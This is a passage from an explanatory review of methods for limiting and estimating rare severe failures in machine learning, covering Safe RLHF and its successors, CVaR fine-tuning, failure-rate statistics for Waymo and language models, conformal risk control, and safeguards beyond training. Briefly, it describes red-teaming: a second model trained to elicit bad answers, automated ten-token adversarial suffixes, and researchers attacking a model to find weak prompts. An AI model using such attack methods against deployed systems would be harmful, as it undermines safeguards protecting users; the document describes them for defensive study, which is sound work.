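RePULSe's advantage also depends on training for long enough. With a weaker penalty for leaving the reference model, training took longer to settle, and RePULSe did much worse than standard methods that had made twice as many updates. The method could struggle even more with a better-trained starting model, which would give so few bad answers that the second model would have little to learn from. Zhao and colleagues leave tests on much larger models to future work, and warn that the second model is in a sense trained to be harmful, so a capable one could do damage if someone stole or leaked it.

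### Limits on expected harm

Another approach is to measure harm separately from helpfulness and limit it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge each one, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model was trained to assign positive costs to harmful answers and negative costs to harmless ones.

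"Safe RLHF" starts from the requirement that every answer should have a cost, C, of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so the paper limits the expected cost instead, requiring E[C] + d ≤ 0, where the developer sets d. Training enforces this limit by maximising the average of R − λC, where R is the reward and λ is the weight given to cost. It raises λ when the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it when the expected cost is below.

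When a limit applies to the average cost, safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of +5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. By the same arithmetic, 999 answers at −10 would offset one at +9,990. Lowering the cost of a harmless refusal from −10 to −12 also improves the objective as much as lowering the cost of a harmful answer from 5 to 3.

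Peng and colleagues replace C with max(C, 0), so that an answer gets no credit for being safer than necessary. The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if the model never gives an answer with a positive cost. They compare this method, RePO, with Safe RLHF on two models.

| Model and training | Mean cost | Safe answers according to the cost model | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
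| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

After Safe RLHF, the 3-billion-parameter model's average cost was well below a limit of zero, but the cost model still rated almost a quarter of its answers as harmful. The Alpaca comparison is less controlled because it used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released.

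*Safe RLHF* also gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that holds with high probability, but it applies to the expected cost, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer, without changing the model's weights.

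### Training on the lowest-scoring answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) applies CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α, to the reward in RLHF. Early in training, the program updates the model on every answer in a batch, so that the model also learns from successful ones. In later batches it gradually drops the answers with the highest returns, until it uses only the fraction α with the lowest. With 100 answers per batch and α = 20%, the last updates use 20 of them.

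They tested this by having models continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. On the most negative film prompts, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) had an average sentiment score of −0.44 with their method, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −2.61 before any fine-tuning. With three runs per method, the gain over RLHF is about two standard errors. The gains on the two toxicity tasks were clearer, at five standard errors or more. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) scored −1.11, compared with −1.51 after RLHF, but in a single run that covered only 70% of the training data.

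The tail in these scores is a set of difficult prompts, and the score is an average over the answers to them, so it would not reveal a rare terrible answer to an ordinary prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues compare values of α from 20% to 40%, which are far too large to isolate rare events. A much smaller α would be wasteful. At α = 0.1%, the model would have to write 1,000 answers for each one that counts. Their method also relies on the main model's own samples, so it doesn't solve the problem that RePULSe addresses.

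### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a new model's costs with a reference model's using first-order stochastic dominance. The new model passes if, for every cost c, it is no more likely than the reference model to give an answer with a cost above c. Equivalently, if we sort each model's costs, the new model's cost is no higher at any position. Extra safety on easy prompts therefore can't make up for higher costs among the worst answers.

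| | Costs of five answers, sorted | Mean | Dominance over the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −8, −4, 0, 3, 6 | −0.6 | |
| Model A | −20, −18, −10, 5, 9 | −6.8 | no |
| Model B | −9, −6, −3, 1, 4 | −2.6 | yes |

But full dominance is hard to train for, and the constraint that Chittepu and colleagues use is looser. It adds up the improvements at positions where the new model is better, leaves out the positions where it is worse, and requires the average improvement to reach a set amount. By this measure, model A scores 7.2 and model B scores 2. Any model that lowers the mean cost by the required amount passes. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no part of the distribution gets worse, which they say is typically nearly true by the end of training.

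The constraint controls the tail of the cost distribution better when it gives extra weight to the highest costs. Chittepu and colleagues tried several weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The last two columns come from HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models gave the less harmful answer, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

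| Weighting | Safe answers according to the cost model | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | similar | 38% | 40% |
| VaR (a single point) | 88% | lower | 40% | 32% |
| CVaR (the tail only) | 97% | lower | 29% | 25% |
| Power (rising towards the tail) | 96% | similar | 30% | 21% |

Safe RLHF gave 93% safe answers. Equal weighting did no better, as we would expect from such a loose constraint. CVaR weighting had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, so the two objectives produced different models. CVaR weighting's lead on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between its three runs, while power weighting's lead is more convincing.

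### One model with adjustable caution

An operator may want a smaller α for a medical service than for a creative writing tool. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes α as an input, so the operator can change it without retraining. The model has five sets of adjustments to some of its parameters, and a small network mixes them according to α. A second network predicts the threshold η in the Rockafellar–Uryasev form of CVaR for each prompt. For the main model, Pythia-70M, the adjustments and the mixing network added about 1% to the 70 million parameters, and training took 8% longer.

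The model was trained at α = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested at the values in between. Its score on prompts from a safety data set is the negative of the cost model's output, averaged over the worst fraction α.

| Model | α = 20% | α = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained separately for the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| Trained only for α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
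| Trained only for α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |

The adjustable model nearly matches models trained separately for each α, and so does the model trained only for α = 10%. This suggests that a developer could train only for caution on this task, but the score measures only harmlessness, and a less cautious setting would be useful mainly for its effect on helpfulness. On film reviews, the adjustable model scored 0.90 at α = 80%, against 0.79 for the most cautious model, although the results varied considerably between runs. Liu and colleagues report similar findings for models with 2.8 and 8 billion parameters.

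Their objective computes CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. Good results on most prompts can so offset terrible answers to a few, as with patients in the earlier comparison of per-input and marginal CVaR. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this by ranking answers from different prompts together.

### The tail of the scores and the tail of harm

All these methods depend on a learned score to find the bad answers. If the reward model gives a dangerous answer a good score, that answer never enters the tail, and training may even make it more common. Harmless nonsense can also take up space in the tail. Zhao and colleagues found that their second model tended to produce nonsense on ordinary prompts. They set a low threshold for bad outputs to avoid counting too much of it, but this missed some undesirable answers.

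The usual training of a reward model also gives little information about how bad the worst answers are. If one answer scores 5 points above another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 99.3% of the time. With a gap of 10 points, it predicts 99.995%. When people prefer the higher-scoring answer, the log loss is 0.007 in the first case and 0.00005 in the second, so getting the larger gap right barely lowers the loss. People would nearly always prefer a polite refusal both to an insult and to working instructions for a poison, and those comparisons alone barely show which of the two is worse. Direct comparisons between harmful answers help to rank them, but still give little information about the size of a large gap. CVaR and RePULSe both use the size of the scores.

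Peng and colleagues' results suggest how much a score can overstate the safety of a model trained on it. The cost model classified 96.1% of RePO's answers on Alpaca-7B as safe, while GPT-4 classified 72.0% as safe. The two evaluations used mostly different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. RePO ranked ahead of Safe RLHF in both, which is some evidence that the improvement was real.

### Wrong preference labels

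Tail objectives magnify the effect of errors in human comparisons, as they do with wrong labels in classification. If a reward model scores every answer in the worst 1% five points too low, the average reward is off by 0.05, but CVaR at α = 1% is off by 5. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) attribute this to CVaR's reweighting form, which can multiply an outcome's weight by up to 1/α.

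They study a learner that receives one comparison in each of K rounds, when an adversary may reverse up to C of the answers. For their method, the total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy is, without constants and logarithms, at most of the order of

(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d · C/(κ · α)

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is the smallest change in preference probability per unit of reward. Going from the full average to the worst 1% multiplies the first term by 10 and the second, which comes from the false labels, by 100. The expression is an upper bound for rewards that are linear in known features, and Ni and Lai checked it in simulations, not on a language model.

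Their defence gives less weight to comparisons where the current reward estimate is very uncertain, because a false label does the most damage there. It reduced the shortfall under four kinds of simulated attack. But comparisons involving rare kinds of answer are likely to be among the most uncertain, so this defence may have the same drawback as DORO.

### Helpfulness and unfamiliar prompts

Caution doesn't always make a model less helpful. RePO raised Alpaca-7B's average helpfulness score by 1.01, while the released Safe RLHF model scored 0.71 below Alpaca-7B. Chittepu and colleagues' CVaR weighting also reduced helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues give a reason to expect some loss of helpfulness eventually. Once a model has the highest possible average return, and the fewest bad outputs possible at that return, reducing bad outputs further must lower the average return. Before training reaches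 that point, a model can improve on both.

A tail over sampled answers also covers only the prompts in the training set. Suppose one real prompt in a million leads the model to a dangerous answer. A set of 20,000 prompts has about a 2% chance of including such a prompt. If it doesn't, neither a smaller α nor a second model that searches for bad answers will add one, so developers also have to search for these prompts. From their second round of training onwards, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the model and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses to the training set.

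RePULSe may help a little here too. Zhao and colleagues used an automated attack to find a ten-token string to append to each of ten prompts left out of training. They counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 answers scored below the threshold for a bad output. Fewer attacks seemed to succeed against models trained with RePULSe, but ten prompts are a small sample, and the scores again came from the reward model.

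## Estimating how often severe failures occur

Training can make severe errors rarer, but developers still have to estimate how often they occur. They can run the system many times and count the failures, but this takes millions of trials if only one in a million fails. Other methods need far fewer trials but rely on assumptions about unseen failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A developer who wants 95% confidence can rule out every p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

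(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

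The 95% describes how often the test catches a bad system. One that fails more than once in a million trials has at most a 5% chance of passing. A good system can also fail the test. If its true rate is one in ten million, there is still a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million trials. With one failure the upper bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the developer should have planned for 4.7 million trials. (Extending the test only after seeing a failure lowers the confidence somewhat below 95%.)

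### What driverless miles can settle

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing a lower rate with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show an injury rate below the human one.

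Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since covered almost the same distance, mostly by carrying passengers, and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The last two columns are approximate counts derived from Waymo's published reductions.

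| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but the difference from 58 is convincing because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 8.8, is still 85% below 58. Results for single cities are weaker. Waymo's figures show a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

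Deaths are too rare to support any conclusion. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would lead to about three deaths, and even a record of zero would fall just short of the 275 million death-free miles needed. There was at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell onto the road, was hit by another car and died. The national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts. Even if it were the only one, a fleet with the national death rate would have one death or none about 20% of the time. Waymo says that it has too few miles to test fatalities separately.

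An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the result for injuries. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The 68% figure is based on only 64 crashes and on the researchers' judgement of which ones a person would have reported. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, because they must report crashes but not mileage.

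### After a software update

Waymo's 271 million miles cover many versions of its software. The company pools the miles because splitting them by version would make each comparison less reliable. The pooled rate fairly summarises what the cars have done so far, but the next version may have faults that earlier ones lacked.

A new version judged only on its own record would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. If the company releases another update before then, the count starts again. The same problem arises with language models, since a developer may replace a model within months.

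Earlier evidence is still useful if the developer knows how much the new version differs from the old one. Suppose the old version fails at most once in a million drives, and the two versions act differently in one drive in 1,000. Without further testing, the new version's failure rate could be as high as about one in 1,000, because it might fail in every drive where it acts differently. But the developer can now concentrate testing on those drives. If the new version handles 3,000 of them without a failure, its failure rate there is probably below one in 1,000, and its overall rate below about two in a million. However, a recorded drive doesn't show how other road users would have responded to the new version's decisions, so the developer has to simulate those responses.

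### Importance sampling

In a simulator, the developer can also make dangerous situations much more common than they really are and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling:

- Choose a simulation distribution in which failures are common.
- Run n scenes drawn from it.
- Give each failure a weight equal to the scene's real probability divided by its probability in the simulation. This weight is the likelihood ratio.
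- Add up the weights of the failures and divide by n.

Suppose one real scene in 100,000 has thick fog, and a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of those scenes and in no others. Its true failure rate is one in a million. The developer simulates 1,000 scenes, half of them with fog. A foggy scene has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If the detector fails in 50 of the 500 foggy scenes, the estimate is

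50 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.000001

which is exactly right. The typical error of such an estimate is about 14%, and ordinary simulation would need over 50 million scenes to do as well.

Suppose the detector also fails in 10% of scenes with a very low sun, which make up one real scene in 50,000. Its true failure rate is three in a million. The developer doesn't know about this weakness, so the simulation includes low sun only at its natural frequency, and the 500 scenes without fog will almost certainly contain none. The estimate stays at about one in a million and its calculated error at about 14%. Importance sampling is still correct on average, but only because about one such experiment in 1,000 would include a low-sun failure. That failure would have a weight of about 2 and push the estimate to nearly 700 times the true rate.

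Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that an estimate can be far too low in this way while its apparent error looks acceptable. They also tested standard methods, including the cross-entropy method, on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. The cross-entropy method gradually moves the simulation distribution towards the failures it finds, and a simple version found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but its estimated relative error was mostly below 5%. A version that allowed for two regions did well, though a developer with a real system would not know how many to allow for.

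### A bound that allows for unseen failures

Arief and colleagues' own method, Deep-PrAE, aims for an upper bound that holds even if the developer's picture of the failures is incomplete. It has four steps:

- The developer runs an initial set of simulations with any search method and labels each as safe or as a failure. A neural network learns to separate the two.
- The program enlarges the network's predicted failure region until it includes every condition that the safe runs have not ruled out.
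- It finds the most likely point in each part of the enlarged region and simulates conditions around all of these points.
- It corrects the results by likelihood ratios. This gives the probability of the enlarged region, which is an upper bound on the true failure rate.

The safe runs can rule out other conditions only under an assumption that Arief and colleagues call orthogonal monotonicity. If a set of conditions causes a failure, any set at least as extreme in every respect must cause one too. For example, if a car avoids a crash when the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it must also avoid one at 4. The assumption would be wrong if hard braking triggered an emergency response that moderate braking did not. Their guarantee also requires the random conditions to follow a bell curve, though they expect this requirement can be relaxed to allow other distributions without heavy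 tails.

On the artificial problem, the true rate always lay between Deep-PrAE's lower and upper bounds. The second test simulated a self-driving car following a human driver whose speed changed at random 15 times in a minute. Ordinary simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Deep-PrAE gave upper and lower bounds, but the true rate was unknown, so this test could not confirm them. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds with Deep-PrAE, and 3.7 months with ordinary simulation.

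No matter how good the sampling is, the estimated failure rate applies only to the simulated world. If the developer has underestimated how often fog occurs, the estimate will give too little weight to failures in fog.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close the other trials came to failing. If the developer can measure this with a score, extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from the worst scores seen to worse ones. For a wide range of distributions, once a score exceeds a high threshold, the chance that it does so by more than x is approximately

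(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means the score has an upper limit.

Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 drives and records how hard the car needed to brake in each. In 100 drives, the required braking exceeded 4 m/s², by an average of 1 m/s². The car can brake at up to 10 m/s² and would crash if it needed more. No drive required that much, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 crashes per million drives. With ξ = 0, extrapolation gives 1% × e^(−6), or about 25 per million. Other values of ξ give very different answers, even if σ changes to keep the average excess at 1 m/s².

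| ξ | Estimated crashes per million drives |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 4 |
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 102 |

With 100 drives above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data cannot rule out any of these values. The extrapolation is more informative than a count of zero, but its result could be far too low. The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. If the sensors never detect a pedestrian, the car may crash without any milder incidents beforehand.

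### Rare outputs of language models

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one user in a million encountered a severe failure each week, that would be about 1,200 failures a week. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 3 million user-weeks without a failure, and 0.25% of those users could provide that many in one week. To show that the rate is below one failure a week across all users, OpenAI would need everyone to use the system for about three weeks without a failure. Someone would also have to recognise every failure. Before release, a developer has far fewer conversations to examine, and even a method that searches for bad answers during training, such as RePULSe, doesn't show how often they will occur in use.

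*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a small version of this problem. It estimates how likely a random input is to make a model choose one particular token as its next output. The models had only one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could check the estimates against frequencies measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

Two of their methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that make the target token more likely, then correct for how unusual those inputs are. Another, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works with the model's activations, the numbers it computes before choosing a token. QLD splits the activations for each input into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the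 target token even though none of the original inputs did. The estimate is sound if the two parts are independent.

Wu and Hilton's results for two of the models are squared errors on a logarithmic scale, averaged over eight kinds of input. These correspond to estimates that are typically off by a factor of 4 to 6 for the two importance sampling methods and 7 to 9 for QLD. Guessing the same probability for every token would be off by a factor of about 13. The results understate the errors to expect in practice because, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Wu and Hilton adjusted the methods' outputs using the true probabilities, which nobody would have outside a test. They made the adjustment partly because the importance sampling methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and so estimated a probability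 of zero.

Parulekar and Liu tested a further method, GA-AMLS, on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It breaks one rare event into several common ones, an approach known as multilevel splitting:

- The program fits a distribution to the model's activations and draws a population from it. It scores each member by how far the target token is from being the model's first choice.
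- It sets a threshold that a certain share of the population exceeds, discards the rest and replaces them with copies of the survivors.
- It changes the copies at random, guided by the fitted distribution, and rejects any change that takes a copy below the threshold.
- It repeats the last two steps with higher thresholds until the target token becomes the first choice, then multiplies the shares together.

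If a tenth of the population survives each of seven rounds, the estimate is 0.1^7, or one in 10 million.

Which method looked better depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates. When they penalised both about equally, GA-AMLS had a smaller loss than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer QLD for that reason, but its overestimates come from a wrong independence assumption and don't guarantee an upper bound. GA-AMLS also made some severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu traced to the fitted distribution having the wrong tail. The measured frequencies are uncertain too. A token with a probability of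 one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a typical error of almost 50%.

A harmful answer usually consists of many tokens, and users' prompts vary more than the random inputs in these tests. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to these conditions by estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The researchers alter the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then use likelihood ratios to correct the estimate for that change. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the unaltered model to give a harmful answer.

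### Forecasting from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) applies extreme value theory to the elicitation probabilities of a set of queries. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model shows a given harmful behaviour when it answers that query, so even queries that have never led to harm get a score. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.01% would usually pass a test in which the model answered it once, but it is clearly more dangerous than one with a probability of 0.000001%.

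They then forecast how the highest elicitation probabilities will grow with the number of queries, by extending a curve whose shape comes from extreme value theory. Suppose the highest probability is typically 0.001% in a set of 100 queries and 0.01% in a set of 1,000. If it kept rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, a set of 100,000 would include a query with a probability of about 1%, and a few hundred attempts at that query would probably produce the harmful behaviour.

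As in the braking example, a small error in the fitted tail can cause a large error in the forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates and testing whether the evaluation set captures the tail. Their forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble those in the test. They hope that past use or a small trial release can provide representative queries for many kinds of danger, but a new way of attacking the model could suddenly change the distribution of queries.

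Alternatively, developers can search directly for queries that cause harm. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong queries. Forecasts and searches rely on different assumptions, so a developer can learn from using both.

### Conformal risk control

Instead of only estimating a failure rate, a developer can adjust the system until the rate meets a target. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with a trained model and n new examples that the model has not seen. The system needs a setting that makes it more cautious, such as a lower threshold for braking. The loss on each example must never rise as caution increases, and it must have a known maximum B. The method then chooses the least cautious setting for which

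(total loss on the n examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ r

where r is the target. The expected loss on the next case is then at most r. This works for any model, however bad, and for any distribution of cases.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n examples and the next case is equally probable. If the developer could see all n + 1 cases and chose a setting that kept their average loss at or below r, the expected loss on the next case would be at most r, because the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The developer can't see the next case, so the formula uses B as its loss. This can only make the chosen setting more cautious, and a more cautious setting never increases the loss.

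Suppose the loss is 1 for each missed pedestrian and 0 otherwise, and the developer wants an expected miss rate of at most 1% in scenes with a pedestrian. With 1,000 such scenes, conformal risk control selects the least cautious threshold that misses no more than nine. For a target of one in a million, it needs at least 999,999 scenes and no misses. The rule of three requires about three times as many because it gives a stronger guarantee. Conformal risk control limits the average over all the sets of examples the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still lead to a threshold with a miss rate above the target. Other versions guarantee with, say, 95% probability that the chosen threshold meets the target, but they need more data.

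Keeping the miss rate low can also cause needless braking. This braking increases with caution, so the developer cannot include it in the loss and has to accept however much the chosen threshold causes. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the miss rate in a small group can be much higher.

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift, so a threshold chosen in dry weather has no guarantee in a flood. It also fails if the examples are consecutive video frames from a few drives and the next case comes from a new drive. As in training, weighting the examples can correct for a known change in the mix of cases.

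### Bounding quantiles instead of means

A model with a low expected loss can still have a few very large losses. In 2022, Jake Snell and colleagues proposed quantile risk control, which can limit the loss at chosen points of the distribution, such as the level that only one case in 1,000 exceeds. The method sorts the losses on a sample of independent examples and calculates how much worse the true distribution could plausibly be than the sample.

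The simplest bound uses only the largest observed loss. The 99.9% quantile is the loss that one case in 1,000 exceeds. The chance that n examples all fall below it is 0.999^n, which drops to 5% at about n = 3,000, so with 3,000 examples the largest observed loss is a 95% upper bound on the quantile. This is the rule of three again, with "exceeds the quantile" in place of "fails".

The quantile is the same as VaR at α = 0.1%, so this bound does not limit the losses beyond it. Bounding CVaR requires a maximum possible loss, B. After 3,000 examples, 0.1% of cases could still have a loss of B even if the developer has seen none, so the upper bound on CVaR at α = 0.1% is B itself. With 30,000 examples, the share of cases that could have this loss without being seen falls to about 0.01%, a tenth of the tail, and the bound on CVaR can fall to about a tenth of B if all the observed losses are close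 to zero. If B is 10,000, the loss assigned to a missed pedestrian, the bound is still about 1,000.

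## Safeguards outside the training objective

Even after 30,000 clean examples, a developer may be unable to show that a model's worst errors are rare enough. A car that uses the model can still be safe if something else catches those errors before they do harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat a model as one component of a larger system of machines and people, and much of that system's safety can come from outside the model. On this view, a pedestrian detector trained by ERM may be acceptable even if its failure rate would be intolerable in a car with no other protection. The other protections have to work in the situations where the detector fails.

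Möller and Hansson, who collected the 24 engineering principles, sorted safety measures into four strategies. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a machine learning counterpart for each strategy.

| Strategy | Engineering example | Machine learning example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A structure that can bear more than its design load | Choosing a model for the worst plausible conditions |
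| Safe failure | A fuse, or a dead man's switch on a train | Passing doubtful cases to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and posted warnings | Publishing the training data for outsiders to check |

### Removing the hazard

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. A flexible model will use any pattern that lowers its training loss, including patterns that won't hold later. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend models that people can interpret and inputs that are causally linked to the outcome.

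They had used this approach at IBM to predict which employees would resign within six months. Because the model was a set of readable rules, the team noticed that some of its best predictors came from contracts that tied people to IBM for a fixed period after it bought their company. That pattern would not last, and average loss on past data would not have revealed the problem.

Deleting an input is not always enough, because other inputs may carry the same information. In a project on loans for solar panels in rural India, applicants' surnames improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points, but they also indicated religion and caste. Even without surnames, a model might infer these from other inputs. With images, there may be no separate input to delete, since a chest drain is part of the X-ray.

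Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that a readable model may score worse on standard tests. In their view, explaining a complex model afterwards is not inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions.

### Reserves for the worst conditions

In mechanical engineering, a safety factor is the highest load a structure can bear without failing, divided by the load it was designed for. For a model, let θ stand for what the developer doesn't know about the conditions of use, such as how common each class will be. R(h, θ) is the model's risk under θ, and R*(θ) is the risk of the best model for someone who knew θ in advance. The developer then chooses h to minimise

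max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

A value of 2 means the model's risk is never more than twice that of a model made for the actual conditions. A safety margin uses the difference R(h, θ) − R*(θ) instead of the ratio.

Suppose the car may be used in clear weather or in fog, and 99% of the training scenes are clear. The table gives costs per 1,000 scenes.

| | Clear | Fog | Training average | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
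|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 10 | | | |
| Model E | 1.1 | 40 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 30 |
| Model F | 2 | 15 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Model G | 3 | 11 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2 |

ERM selects E, the ratio selects F and the difference selects G. Under the ratio, tripling a small cost in clear weather is worse than increasing a large cost by half in fog. If the costs measure harm, the difference seems the better criterion, because it measures the extra harm. DRO over the same two conditions would also select G, since it compares only the highest cost of each option.

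Both kinds of reserve require an estimate of R*(θ), perhaps from a separate model trained only on fog. They also cover only the conditions on the developer's list, so a dust storm that nobody thought of would have no θ and would not be covered.

Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a similar ratio for fairness, limiting the expected harm to a protected group to at most 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. A developer could meet that limit by making the model worse for everyone else, so total harm also needs a limit.

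### Declining to predict

A model with a reject option can return no prediction when its answer would be unreliable, and a person then decides. Suppose the cost function assigns 100 to a missed disease, 1 to a false alarm and 0.2 to a doctor's review, and the doctor is always right. If p is the probability of disease, classifying the patient as healthy has an expected cost of 100p, and classifying the patient as ill has an expected cost of 1 − p. Review has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.2% and 80%. Below that range the model can classify the patient as healthy, and above it the model can classify the patient as ill.

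The rule is only as reliable as p. Confidence is usually lowest near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to the other. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider this reasonable where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary there runs through the overlap between the classes. Where data are sparse, the boundary may depend entirely on the model's inductive bias, so distance from it is a poor measure of confidence.

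For example, suppose all the training patients had a blood reading between 0 and 10, and the model learned to switch from "healthy" to "ill" at 5, with

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reading − 5)))

A new patient has a reading of 30. The formula puts the chance that this patient is healthy at about one in 70 billion, although the training set contains no reading above 10. The true cause might be a broken instrument or a different disease. A reject rule based only on p would accept this case with more confidence than any case in the training set.

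Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person always examine cases with a rare combination of features. In the IBM data, for example, one employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and there was nobody similar to compare them with. To flag such cases, the program needs a separate measure of how unusual each case is. This is difficult when there are many inputs, because almost every case is unusual in some respect and people can't review them all.

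Review also takes time, and a car that has milliseconds to act can't wait for a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh think only something like a dead man's switch would work at that speed. Stopping is not always safe either. During the San Francisco blackout, some of Waymo's cars blocked the road while they waited for remote staff.

### Procedures around the model

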